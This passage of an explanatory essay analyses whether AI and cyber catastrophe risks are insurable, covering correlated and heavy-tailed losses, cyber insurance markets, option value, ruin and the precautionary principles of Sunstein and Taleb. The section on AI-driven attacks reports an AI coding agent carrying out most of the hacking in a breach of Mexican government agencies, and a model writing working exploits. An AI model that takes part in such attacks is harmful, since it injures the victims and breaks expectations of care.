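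An insurer could hold enough capital for the disaster, but its customers would have to pay for it. Suppose each firm's expected loss is $10,000 a year and investors want 8 percent a year for putting their capital at risk. If losses are independent, the capital adds about $220 to each firm's annual premium. If a bad year comes once a decade, it adds about $2,600. Holding enough for the thousand-year disaster would add about $25,000, so each firm would pay $35,000 a year to cover an expected loss of $10,000. Many firms would sensibly decline, and the risk could go uninsured even though everyone agreed on its probability.

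Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance. A reinsurer may take a fixed share of an insurer's premiums and claims, or pay only the part of a loss above some threshold. Like ordinary insurance, reinsurance works by pooling losses that are unlikely to happen together. A reinsurer that covers storms in one country and earthquakes in another will rarely pay for both in the same year. If one event strikes the customers of every insurer at once, reinsurance moves the loss to fewer companies but doesn't reduce it.

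The 1-in-200 standard accepts that some insurers will fail. An insurer that exactly met it each year would have a 22 percent chance of failing within fifty years. If a thousand insurers with unrelated risks all exactly met it, about five would fail each year, and the others could take on their customers. If they were all exposed to the same risk, there would be no failures in most years, but about once every 200 years they would all fail together.

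### What do heavy-tailed losses do?

So far, each claim has cost $1 million, but real cyber losses vary widely. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) cites an estimate that the median loss from a cyber incident is now nearly $3 million, while the costliest tenth of incidents in 2024 averaged over $28 million. According to *Ten Key Questions on Cyber Risk*, researchers have proposed modeling the size of cyber losses with a log-normal distribution or a power law. Both are heavy-tailed, which means that very large losses are much more likely than under a bell curve.

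Under a power law, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss and α measures how fast large losses become rare. If α is 1.5, a loss is about 3 percent as likely to exceed 10x as to exceed x. This value is only an illustration, but an α this low weakens each of the insurer's defences.

- Reserves depend on the average loss, which is three times the smallest loss when α is 1.5. About 81 percent of losses are below that average. An insurer with a short record will usually have seen too few of the big ones and will set its reserves too low. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite and no premium is high enough for unlimited cover.
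- Pooling still works when α is 1.5, but slowly. To halve the relative variation, an insurer needs about eight times as many policies, compared with four times as many for ordinary losses.
- Reinsurance contracts normally have a ceiling. Suppose a reinsurer pays for the part of a loss between $100 million and $300 million. A $1 billion loss would leave the insurer with $800 million to pay.
- Capital set at the 1-in-200 level falls much further short. If an insurer's yearly losses follow this power law, the losses above that level are on average three times as large as the level itself.

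Insurers mostly deal with heavy-tailed losses by capping what each policy pays. If no policy pays more than $10 million, a $3 billion breach at one customer costs the insurer $10 million, and the customer bears the rest. Caps do less for correlated losses, because 10,000 policies capped at $10 million each could still produce $100 billion of claims.

### Berliner's criteria

Insurance scholars often judge a new risk against a list of criteria that Berliner published in 1982. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, count eight:

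1. Randomness. Losses should happen by chance, so that nobody can arrange or predict a particular one. Fire usually passes this test and arson by the owner fails it.
2. Maximum possible loss. The insurer has to be able to pay the largest claim it could face and stay solvent.
3. Average loss per event. The insurer needs a reasonable estimate of this to set a price, and it should be moderate compared with the insurer's funds.
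4. Loss exposure. There have to be enough policyholders and enough losses for the total to be predictable.
5. Information asymmetry. Customers know more than the insurer about their own risks. If the gap is too wide, the riskiest customers will buy the most cover, and moral hazard will be hard to control.
6. Premium. The price has to cover the insurer's costs and still be worth paying. The $35,000 premium for a $10,000 expected loss would probably fail here.
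7. Cover limits. The cap on payments has to be low enough for the insurer to bear and high enough to be useful to the customer.
8. Public policy. The cover has to be legal and shouldn't encourage harm. Insurance that pays ransoms to hackers is a disputed case, since it may make ransom attacks more profitable.

Independence is not a separate criterion on this list, although much of the mathematics depends on it. Leung and colleagues make it one in their own shorter version.

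Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, applied Berliner's criteria to 994 cases of cyber loss. They found serious problems with interrelated losses, lack of data and information asymmetry, which they thought were holding back a sustainable market. US cyber insurance premiums nevertheless grew from $4.1 billion in 2020 to $9.1 billion in 2024, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* by the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. So a risk can do badly on several criteria and still support a sizeable insurance business, because insurers can charge more, cap their payments or refuse to cover the worst part of the risk.

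### What the fraud analogy requires

Berliner's list is for an insurer deciding whether to sell a policy. The argument from card fraud to AI is broader, that society can allow some losses because someone will compensate for them. Six conditions matter for that argument.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it | Does card fraud meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Losses are many | The total is unpredictable | Yes, with millions of cases a year in Britain alone |
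| Losses are roughly independent | Extra policyholders stop reducing the risk | Mostly, although one data theft can expose many cards |
| Losses are bounded | A single loss can exceed all the premiums | Yes, since cards have spending limits and accounts have balances |
| Past data can measure them | Nobody knows the right price or the right amount of prevention | Yes, banks can calculate the rate every quarter |
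| Money can repay them | Payment leaves the victim with the harm | Largely, apart from the worry and lost time |
| Payer and victim both survive | There is no one to pay or no one to receive | Yes |

The precision of an estimated loss rate depends on the number of past losses. If the underlying rate is steady and the losses are independent, an estimate based on k losses has a typical relative error of about 1/√k. A hundred losses therefore give the rate to within about 10 percent, and ten thousand to within about 1 percent. A single loss shows little more than that such losses can happen. Even a very long record is of limited use if criminals have since changed their methods.

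Repaying a loss and surviving it are separate conditions. An insurer may stay solvent but be unable to repair the harm, or it may go bankrupt owing money that would have repaired it. A system can also keep running without repaying most victims, as the European bank transfer system does, but then repayment can't be the reason for tolerating its losses.

A loss that doesn't meet the first condition may still be insurable. An insurer with plenty of capital can cover one unusual risk if the possible payment is small compared with everything else it covers. Meeting one condition can therefore partly make up for missing another. For example, a firm limit on the payment makes it less important to know the probability exactly. But the insurer must survive in every case, because no premium or policy wording helps if it no longer exists when the claim arrives.

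### Cyber insurance as a test

Cyber insurance is a useful test of these conditions because it covers both frequent, ordinary attacks and a possible worldwide failure. A typical policy pays for the customer's losses, such as data restoration, lost income and sometimes ransoms, and for claims by people whose data the customer has lost.

Ordinary breaches come fairly close to meeting the conditions. According to the NAIC, American insurers had about 4.4 million cyber policies in force in 2024 and received nearly 50,000 claims. That is about 1.1 claims per 100 policies, near the rate in the 10,000-firm example. Pain and Romanosky report that insurance pays close to 70 percent of an incident's costs for small and medium-sized policyholders in the United States, Canada and Britain.

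The business also makes money in most years. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that AM Best, a company that rates insurers, put the American cyber loss ratio at 53% for 2025. This means insurers set aside about 53 cents of each premium dollar for claims and had the rest for expenses and profit. The ratio rose for the second year in a row and passed 50% for the first time since a wave of ransomware attacks during the pandemic. AM Best expects insurers to have trouble reversing the rise while prices keep falling.

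Loss ratios varied widely around the average, from 9 percent at Beazley to 96 percent at Starr among the twenty largest insurance groups in the NAIC's 2024 table. Some of that spread may come from differences in customers and policies, and some from luck. Either way, a single insurer's results can be much less steady than the market's.

The wave of ransomware attacks during the pandemic is good evidence for people who expect losses to be repeated and correctable. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, describes how insurers responded by raising prices, capping ransomware payments and demanding better security. American cyber premiums grew by 61 percent in 2021 and another 48 percent in 2022. There were enough attacks for insurers to see what was happening, and the losses were small enough that insurers were still in business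 when policies came up for renewal.

Insurance covers only a small part of cyber losses, though. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects worldwide premiums of $16.4 billion in 2026 and $17.1 billion in 2027. Estimates of the yearly cost of cyber incidents range from about $1 trillion to over $10 trillion, and Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that around 99 percent of losses are uninsured. The cost estimates are very rough, but even the lowest is about sixty times Swiss Re's premium projections.

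Low demand explains much of the gap. Swiss Re estimates that 60 to 70 percent of large companies buy cyber cover, but only 10 to 20 percent of small and medium-sized ones do, and even fewer of the very smallest. Large companies often buy too little. In the United States they buy an average of about $120 million of cover, and about ten losses a year worldwide have exceeded that. Some losses are larger than any policy on sale. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, estimated that a cyberattack in 2024 cost it $2.87 billion. One source told Currat and colleagues that a large company could buy at most around $750 million of cover.

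The data are weaker because companies often keep quiet about attacks, and attackers change their methods so quickly that old records can be misleading. Currat and colleagues report disagreement about whether insurers charge too much, out of caution, or too little, because they have never experienced a truly systemic event. Forecasts of the market's size also differ. Munich Re expects premiums of about $28 billion by 2030, according to Dyson (2026), who interviewed insurers for S&P Global. If premiums kept growing at the 5 percent a year that Swiss Re has seen since 2022, they would reach only about $20 billion.

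### What if every policyholder has the same supplier?

Accumulation risk is the danger that one event will cause many claims. Currat and colleagues consider it the most pressing concern in cyber insurance, ahead of the average ransomware attack. Three companies provide over 60 percent of the world's cloud computing, and each had a significant outage in 2025. Policyholders in Germany and Japan may depend on the same software, which undermines the usual reinsurance strategy of spreading risks around the world.

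The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 came close to demonstrating the problem when it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Fortune 500 companies lost an estimated $5.4 billion. An Amazon cloud outage in October 2025 affected around 70,000 organisations, and estimates of the insured losses ranged from $38 million to $581 million. The highest estimate was fifteen times the lowest even though the outage had already happened, and insurers have even less information when they price a future one.

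Cyber insurers survived both events. They could probably also survive a repeat of NotPetya, malware that spread through company networks around the world in 2017 and caused over $10 billion in damage by one estimate. Insurers have covered about $3 billion of that. The same payout would be about 18 percent of the cyber premiums Swiss Re projects for 2026, which would make for a bad but manageable year. A broker at Marsh told Dyson that the market is now big enough to withstand some major losses. That claim is reasonable for losses of the size seen so far, but we can't infer much from it about an event ten times larger, which would cost insurers nearly twice their annual premiums.

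Much of the loss would pass to reinsurers. Currat and colleagues report that primary insurers passed 50 to 75 percent of their cyber premiums to reinsurers between 2022 and 2024, and the five largest reinsurers account for 62 percent of cyber premiums. The NAIC warns that if one or more of them withdrew, it could substantially affect other insurers. Reinsurers in turn pass on only a limited part of the risk.

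Some insurers sell part of their risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* puts cyber bonds at only 1.3 percent of the catastrophe bond market. There had been one new cyber deal in 2026 by mid-July, worth $35 million and covering major cloud outages. S&P attributes the small number of deals mainly to plentiful ordinary reinsurance, though investors also remain cautious about the most extreme losses.

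Competition may be making accumulation worse. As prices fall, some insurers attract customers by covering income lost when a supplier suffers a cyber incident. Dyson reports new products of this kind for small suppliers after a 2025 cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for over a month. This cover is valuable to the businesses that buy it, but it exposes the insurer to many claims from one failure. S&P Global Ratings warns that it adds meaningful accumulation risk, though the agency still thinks a gradual rise in prices is more likely than a period of heavy losses.

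### War and state-backed attacks

NotPetya also exposed a problem with policy wording. About 85 percent of the insured losses came through property policies that neither mentioned nor excluded cyberattacks. Insurers call this "silent cyber" cover. They had taken on a worldwide correlated risk without meaning to or charging for it.

Some insurers refused to pay, and their customers sued. The drug company Merck, which had reported losses of $870 million, held property policies that excluded hostile or warlike action. Its insurers argued that the exclusion applied because Russia was behind the malware. In *Merck v. ACE American* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled against the insurers, and the parties later settled. The court was interpreting old wording written for conventional warfare, so the ruling does not determine how newer exclusions will work.

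Insurers rewrote their policies. In 2019 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover, told its members to state clearly whether each policy covered cyber losses. It later issued guidance on excluding losses from war and from some state-backed cyberattacks outside war. Many policies also exclude losses from failures of electricity grids, undersea cables and other infrastructure. Currat and colleagues note that courts may not yet have tested the state-backed exclusion. Governments may take a long time to identify an attacker, or fail to, and meanwhile customers may not know whether their insurer will pay.

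These exclusions make the remaining business look more like card fraud, because they remove some of the losses most likely to strike thousands of firms together and leave the insurer with losses that are closer to independent. But a hacked company still suffers the excluded loss, and it may have nobody to reimburse it. A loss ratio of 53 therefore measures only the cyber losses that insurers have agreed to cover, and it makes cyber risk as a whole look more insurable than it is. Pain and Romanosky, writing for an association of insurance companies, say that some cyber risks are uninsurable because they are too large or too uncertain.

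### Should governments cover the rest?

Currat and colleagues suggest dividing losses into layers. Companies would prevent what they could, and insurers and reinsurers would pay for insured losses up to some limit. Governments might provide a backstop by promising to pay losses too large for private insurers to carry. They would offer it only to companies that had bought private cover, and would state in advance how much they were willing to pay.

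Several countries already have similar schemes for terrorism. Britain's Pool Re, a government-backed reinsurer, has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018. France's scheme also covers physical damage, with unlimited state support once private reinsurance runs out. The German and Dutch schemes cover losses without physical damage as well. The American programme pays only if the government certifies the attack as terrorism.

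These schemes would leave large gaps. A cyberattack can stop a company's business for weeks without damaging a building, so the British and French schemes would not cover many of the losses companies fear most. Because the schemes are for terrorism, none seems designed for an accident like the CrowdStrike outage, which a general cyber backstop would also have to cover.

A backstop could also create moral hazard among both companies and insurers. Currat and colleagues would reduce it by making insurers keep part of each loss and by requiring strong security in exchange for access. They think a government that promised nothing and then paid for everything after a disaster would create worse incentives. Governments may find it hard to avoid this, since voters and businesses will ask for help whether or not it was promised.

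### Have AI-driven attacks reached the claims?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks with little human help. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. The model produced working attacks 181 times when given one set of flaws in the Firefox browser, while its predecessor had managed two in several hundred attempts. Currat and colleagues worry that someone could use a similar model to exploit widely shared software and cause losses at thousands of insured organisations at once. They also see a possible benefit, since Firefox's maker, Mozilla, used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws.

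Attackers have already used weaker models in serious attacks. In February 2026, a single hacker used commercial AI coding tools to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal over 150 gigabytes of data. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carried out an estimated 75 percent of the remote hacking activity.

By the summer of 2026, insurers had not seen many mass claims triggered by AI agents that find weaknesses quickly. "We haven't necessarily seen it so much yet," Christopher Burgess of the insurer Markel told Dyson. He said AI had so far mainly meant better phishing emails, other forms of deception and deepfakes. Swiss Re also describes AI-related cyber claims as limited. It thinks AI is mostly making existing kinds of attack worse, and that ordinary cyber policies may already cover some of the resulting losses.

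Claims in general are rising. David Warr of the insurer QBE told Dyson that his company was definitely seeing more. AI's contribution is hard to measure because insurers may not be able to tell whether an attacker used it. American claims had already risen by almost 40 percent in 2024, well before Mythos. Insurers' confidence may also partly reflect delay, because companies can take months to discover a breach and lawsuits from their customers take longer still.

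The lack of a surge in claims is better evidence about routine attacks than about a worldwide one. If AI had doubled the number of ordinary breaches, insurers that receive tens of thousands of claims a year would probably notice fairly soon. But suppose AI had tripled the yearly chance of a single attack that hits thousands of firms, from 1 percent to 3 percent. The chance of a first year without one would fall only from 99 percent to 97 percent, and the claims would most likely look the same.

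## What changes when a loss cannot be undone?

Cyber insurers recovered from the ransomware attacks of the pandemic years because they survived and learned what to charge. Some losses leave nobody able to recover this way. When people call a loss irreversible, they may mean that no payment can make up for it, that those it destroys can't learn from it, or that it ends all their later gains. A loss can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others.

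| Loss | Can money make up for it? | Can the loser learn from it? | Can the loser still make later gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen card payment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A gambler's whole fortune | Yes, if someone provides a new stake | Yes | Only with a new stake |
| A city's ancient forest | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| A driver's life | No | No, though other drivers can | No, though society can |
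| Human extinction | No | No | No |

If the people at risk would not survive a failure, they can't learn from it, so they have to get their precautions right beforehand. A loss that ends all later gains is also far larger than the immediate damage, and averaging over many possible outcomes can hide this.

### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

Since the 1970s, economists have studied decisions that people survive but can't reverse. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness area when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth to people. Developers can build on the land later, but they can't turn a built-up area back into wilderness. Arrow and Fisher showed that the chance to learn more gives people an extra reason to leave the land alone for now. Option value is the extra benefit of keeping the choice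 open until more is known.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a similar choice, a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Suppose a government would gain $100 million immediately by building such a road now. There is a 90 percent chance that the forest has little other value, in which case the road brings in another $1 billion, and a 10 percent chance that the forest protects the city from floods, in which case losing it costs $6 billion.

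The government could also wait for a study that will settle the question. It would give up the early gain of 1, but it would build only if the forest turned out not to matter.

| Choice | Early gain | Expected later result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 | 4 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Wait without a study, then build | 0 | 3 | 3 |
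| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner who compared only building now with never building would build now, and would do 5 worse on average than one who waited for the study. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often. This is true even of planners who don't mind risk, since the totals in the table are plain averages.

The option value in this example is 6, the difference between waiting with a study and waiting without one. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied the same reasoning to business investment and concluded that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when waiting would cost more than the expected value of the information gained. Deferring the road costs 1 and the information is worth 6, so the government should wait. If deferring cost 7, the government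 should build at once and accept the risk of flooding.

The study could justify the delay even if it missed most dangerous sites. If it never raises a false alarm and detects a dangerous site with probability d, waiting is worth 3 + 6d, which is more than 4 as long as d is above one in six.

The results of Arrow and Fisher, and of Henry, apply to all-or-nothing choices and to projects whose benefits rise in proportion to their size. In other cases, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favours caution more often than economists had generally recognised, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

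### What if people can learn only by acting?

Waiting is worth 9 only because the study finishes before the government has to decide. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay has no benefit if it can't resolve the uncertainty. Without a study, waiting is worth 3 and building now is worth 4, so building now becomes the better choice.

A small trial may be better still. Suppose the government can learn whether the forest matters only by building, and it starts with a tenth of the road. It gains 0.1 at once. If the site is safe, it completes the road and gains 10. If the site is dangerous, it stops, having lost a tenth of the forest, worth 6. The expected value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.5, more than twice that of building the whole road at once.

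This works because the harm is proportional to the size of the trial. If clearing the first tenth of the forest caused the whole loss of 60, the trial would be worth only 3.1. People who expect AI failures to be correctable and people who fear one decisive failure disagree mainly about which of these trials AI development resembles.

The example also treats the loss of 60 as one the government can bear before moving on to other projects. If the flood permanently destroyed the city, there would be no other projects, and the expected value of this one decision would leave out most of what was at stake.

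### How does a small risk add up?

If a merchant loses 0.1 percent of its sales to fraud each year, its loss rate after a century is still 0.1 percent. A 0.1 percent yearly chance of ruin accumulates, because ruin has to happen only once. Ruin is a loss after which the exposed party can't continue, so later gains can't make up for it. If the yearly chance is a constant q, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − q)^n, and the chance of ruin within that time is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

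| Yearly chance of ruin | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that it is a mistake to judge each risk of ruin as a one-off. If a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin seems reasonable today, the same reasoning will justify another tomorrow. After about 7,000 such risks, ruin is more likely than not. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

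That conclusion is too strong for a risk that ends or shrinks quickly. If the yearly chance of ruin starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the yearly chances add up to 2 percent, and the chance of ruin over all future time is also about 2 percent. In general, there is some chance of surviving forever if the yearly chances of ruin (each below 100 percent) add up to a finite total, and no chance if they don't.

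It can make sense to accept a short dangerous period to reach a safer one. But anyone who proposes to take a 1 percent risk of ruin "just this once" needs a good explanation for why nobody will take a similar risk again. In a competitive industry, the next firm could make the same case for its own project.

### How can a favourable average hide ruin?

If a bet multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes everything, each round multiplies expected wealth by 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. After 20 rounds, a player who began with $1,000 has an expected wealth of about $404,000. But the chance of having any money left is only 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. The average is high because each player who still has money has about $3.3 million.

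Each additional round raises the player's expected wealth but lowers their chance of survival. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is more than ten trillion times the stake, and the chance of survival is about 1 in 38,000.

A group can do much better than a single player. Suppose a thousand people make separate bets and share their money equally after every round. About 900 of them win each time, and their winnings give the other 100 a new stake, so everyone's wealth grows by roughly 35 percent a round. But sharing, like any insurance pool, offers no protection if one spin of a wheel decides all thousand bets. Humanity is in that position when it bets on its own survival, because there is no other humanity to help it start again.

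A single player can also do well by staking only part of their wealth each round. If they stake a fraction f, the long-run growth rate of their wealth is 0.9 × ln(1 + 0.5f) + 0.1 × ln(1 − f), which is highest when f is 0.7. After 20 rounds at that fraction, the median player has about 20 times their starting wealth, and even an unlucky player has something left. This strategy does not help when the player has no choice but to stake everything.

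### Should people average over time instead?

In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) argue that expected values are the wrong guide for most gambles with wealth. An expected value averages over many parallel copies of a gamble, but a person lives through only one sequence of outcomes. A process is ergodic when its average across many copies equals its average over a long time, and wealth that multiplies from round to round is usually not ergodic. Peters and Gell-Mann would therefore judge a gamble by how fast one person's wealth would grow over time.

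*Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) traces the difference to the order in which two limits are taken. Average wealth in the all-or-nothing bet grows by 35 percent a round if the number of players is taken to infinity first, but a single player who keeps betting for an unlimited number of rounds goes broke.

The gap between average and typical results can also appear without total ruin. Suppose that in each round a player's wealth rises by 50 percent if a coin lands heads and falls by 40 percent if it lands tails. The average gain is 5 percent a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 percent a round.

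The usual reply is that economists' expected utility theory already covers such bets. In this theory, people assign each outcome a utility, a number for how much they value it, and choose the gamble with the highest average utility rather than the highest average wealth. Whether someone should keep playing the all-or-nothing bet then depends on how they value wealth. The table assumes a starting wealth of 1.

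| Utility of wealth w | Best way to play, staking everything each round |
|---|---|
| w | Never stop |
| √w | Never stop |
| w/(1 + w) | Stop after three wins |
| ln w | Never start |

The logarithmic player makes the same choice as someone who follows Peters and Gell-Mann because, as they show, averaging growth over time produces a logarithm whenever gains and losses multiply wealth. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) also notes that the two approaches are equivalent under certain conditions, but finds that these conditions fail for gambles on when a payment will arrive.

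So expected utility theory can handle ruin, but mild risk aversion may not be enough to prevent it. The player with utility √w dislikes risk but would keep betting until almost certainly broke, because each round multiplies expected utility by about 1.10. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) describes a gamble in which expected utility rises by 5 percent a round, but nearly every player's own utility eventually falls by about 5 percent a round. A defender of the theory could answer that someone who values the rare, enormous win that much should accept the gamble.

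Peters's method doesn't require asking people about their values, but it applies only when wealth can grow over a long run. A gamble that humanity takes once has no long run, so people deciding whether to take it still have to judge how bad the loss would be, which neither theory determines.

### Sunstein's two precautionary principles

Precautionary principles are rules for acting on dangers that science hasn't yet confirmed. The best-known version, in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2006) proposes separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm.

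His Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle builds on option value. When regulators face an irreversible harm and don't know how large or likely it is, they should give up some benefits now to keep the ability to prevent it later. In the road example, that means giving up as much as 6 in early gains. His Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst cases when catastrophic outcomes are possible. Either principle can apply without the other, because a country may recover from a catastrophic financial crash but may lose a small wetland forever.

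Preserving options sometimes requires changing course. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes keeping options open as paying a premium to "freeze the status quo" while new information arrives. This works for an uncut forest but works poorly for climate change. Some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, so a government that carries on as usual while it studies the problem is making an irreversible choice. It may have to cut emissions now to preserve its options.

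Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, also distinguishes option value from another sense people may give to irreversibility, in which the thing lost, such as a species, is different in kind from anything offered in its place. In Sunstein's view, this difference doesn't make the thing infinitely valuable or determine how much regulators should spend to protect it. He points out that people put prices on irreversible losses, or at least on the risk of them. Many workers, for example, accept a slightly higher risk of death for higher pay, though hardly any would accept certain death for any wage.

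### Taleb's rule against ruin

Taleb and colleagues propose a much stricter rule for a smaller group of risks. If an action might cause global ruin, its proponents would have to show with near certainty that it is safe. Other risks would remain subject to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

If harm is measured by how much is destroyed and for how long, destruction that lasts forever counts as infinite harm. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so no finite benefit can outweigh the risk. Ruin is comparable to an absorbing barrier, a mathematical term for a point that a process can reach but never leave, because a ruined society loses its future, however promising that future was.

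They also argue that people can't wait for evidence of ruin, because it would arrive too late to act on. Surviving so far is weak evidence of safety, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the next round safe. For the same reason, they think doubts about scientific models should make people more cautious. Someone who distrusts climate models has to allow for a wider range of outcomes, including some worse than the models predict.

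The rule allows a good deal of risk-taking. Taleb and colleagues don't apply it to crossing the road, because one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else. They would also use cost-benefit analysis to judge small amounts of nuclear power, since an accident would do local damage. They argue that progress has come from experiments in which mistakes were limited, and that "local failure serves as information for improvement". The partial road was such an experiment.

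They do apply the rule to genetically modified crops, on the grounds that the crops can spread, breed with wild plants and reach almost everyone's food. This part of their argument is weaker. They say analysts can tell whether a risk is systemic by studying how harm would spread, without estimating its probability. But a crop's ability to spread around the world shows only that its effects could be widespread, and the rule requires that they could also be ruinous.

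### Is every choice irreversible?

Sunstein acknowledges that "all losses are irreversible, simply because time is linear". A man who plays tennis instead of working can't get the afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, people can't have the oil when they otherwise would have. A rule against all irreversible losses would therefore forbid both drilling and waiting.

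This is a good objection to treating irreversibility alone as a reason to stop. It is less of a problem for a rule about ruin, because choices differ greatly in how many later options they remove. The tennis player can spend other afternoons differently and the oil can still be extracted later, but an extinct society has no choices left.

Forgone benefits are a harder problem, because the people who miss out may die. Some supporters of genetically modified crops argue that the crops could prevent hunger, and that "golden rice", which contains a precursor of vitamin A, could help poor people who lack the vitamin. Taleb and colleagues reply that this is like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and that there are safer remedies, such as adding vitamins to ordinary food and using less American corn for fuel. Their reply is persuasive if those remedies will reach the people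 in need. If they won't, a ban could cause deaths, which are also irreversible.

Deaths caused by delaying a technology can be weighed against extinction without treating either as infinitely bad. Suppose a five-year delay would lead to 50,000 deaths that the technology could have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it would lose, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 160,000. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay. But this calculation assumes that people would use the five years to make the technology safer. If they learned nothing and then went ahead anyway, the delay would lead to 50,000 deaths without reducing the risk of extinction.

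### Can precaution forbid both acting and abstaining?

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, which hold that a lack of decisive evidence is no excuse for refusing to regulate. He objects to strong versions because every option, including doing nothing, carries risks, so trying to avoid all risks would rule out every option.

The same thing can happen with ruin. Suppose a society faces a 0.1 percent chance of ruin every year from pandemics, wars and other dangers. A new technology would carry a one-time 1 percent chance of ruin when people first used it, but would then halve the yearly risk.

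| | Without the technology | With the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ruin at the start | 0% | 1% |
| Yearly chance of ruin afterwards | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Chance of surviving a century | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| Average survival time | 1,000 years | 1,980 years |

A society that refused every new risk of ruin would reject the technology and be less likely to survive the century. On these figures, a society that cares only about the next hundred years should accept an initial risk of up to about 4.9 percent. This depends on the technology reducing the other dangers as promised. If it did nothing to reduce them, using it would shorten average survival by ten years.

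Taleb and colleagues are sceptical of such promises. They warn that removing one threat often creates another, and that stopping the activity causing the danger is usually wiser. Their warning is a good reason to demand strong evidence for the halved yearly risk. But their advice to stop the activity doesn't help much with a danger such as a natural pandemic, which people can't end that way.

Treating ruin as infinitely bad makes this choice impossible to analyse, because both options carry some chance of ruin and therefore infinite expected harm. By the same reasoning, a benefit that lasted for ever would be infinitely good. One solution is to choose whichever option has the lower total probability of ruin, but following that rule strictly would mean giving up any amount of health, freedom or wealth to reduce the probability by one part in a trillion.

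Taleb and colleagues tolerate some probability of ruin in practice, but their rule doesn't specify how much. They say that some risks are small enough to treat as zero, and that where extreme events are very rare, an increase in the chance of ruin from 10^−40 to 10^−30 is not worth worrying about. This is sensible, but it doesn't fit their claim that ruin is infinitely bad, since infinity multiplied by 10^−30 is still infinity.

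## Can a tolerable probability of catastrophe still be set?

Regulators of reactors, aircraft and spacecraft set limits on the estimated probability of a disaster. They can't check a loss rate every quarter, as the EU does with card fraud, because disasters are too rare.

### Limits in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for reactors in 1986. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, explains that the Commission started from the principle that living near a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health. It took this to mean that a neighbour's risk of dying in a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of their risk of dying in other accidents. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the reactor may add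 an annual risk of one in 2 million. A similar limit applies to deaths from cancer.

Nobody can observe a risk that small, so the NRC also has targets for events that would come before any deaths. The chance of severe damage to a reactor's core should be below 1 in 10,000 per year. A hundred reactors that only just met this target would have about one such accident a century. The Commission calls the figure a benchmark, not a legal requirement. It also proposed that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be below 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor per year, but its staff never found a practical definition of "large". They concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health goals, and the Commission let them stop looking for one.

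In 1980, the NRC's advisers suggested that one accident with many early deaths should count for more than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. They proposed a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2. If this is an exponent applied to the number of deaths, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 4,000 deaths. The 1986 health goals don't include this kind of weighting.

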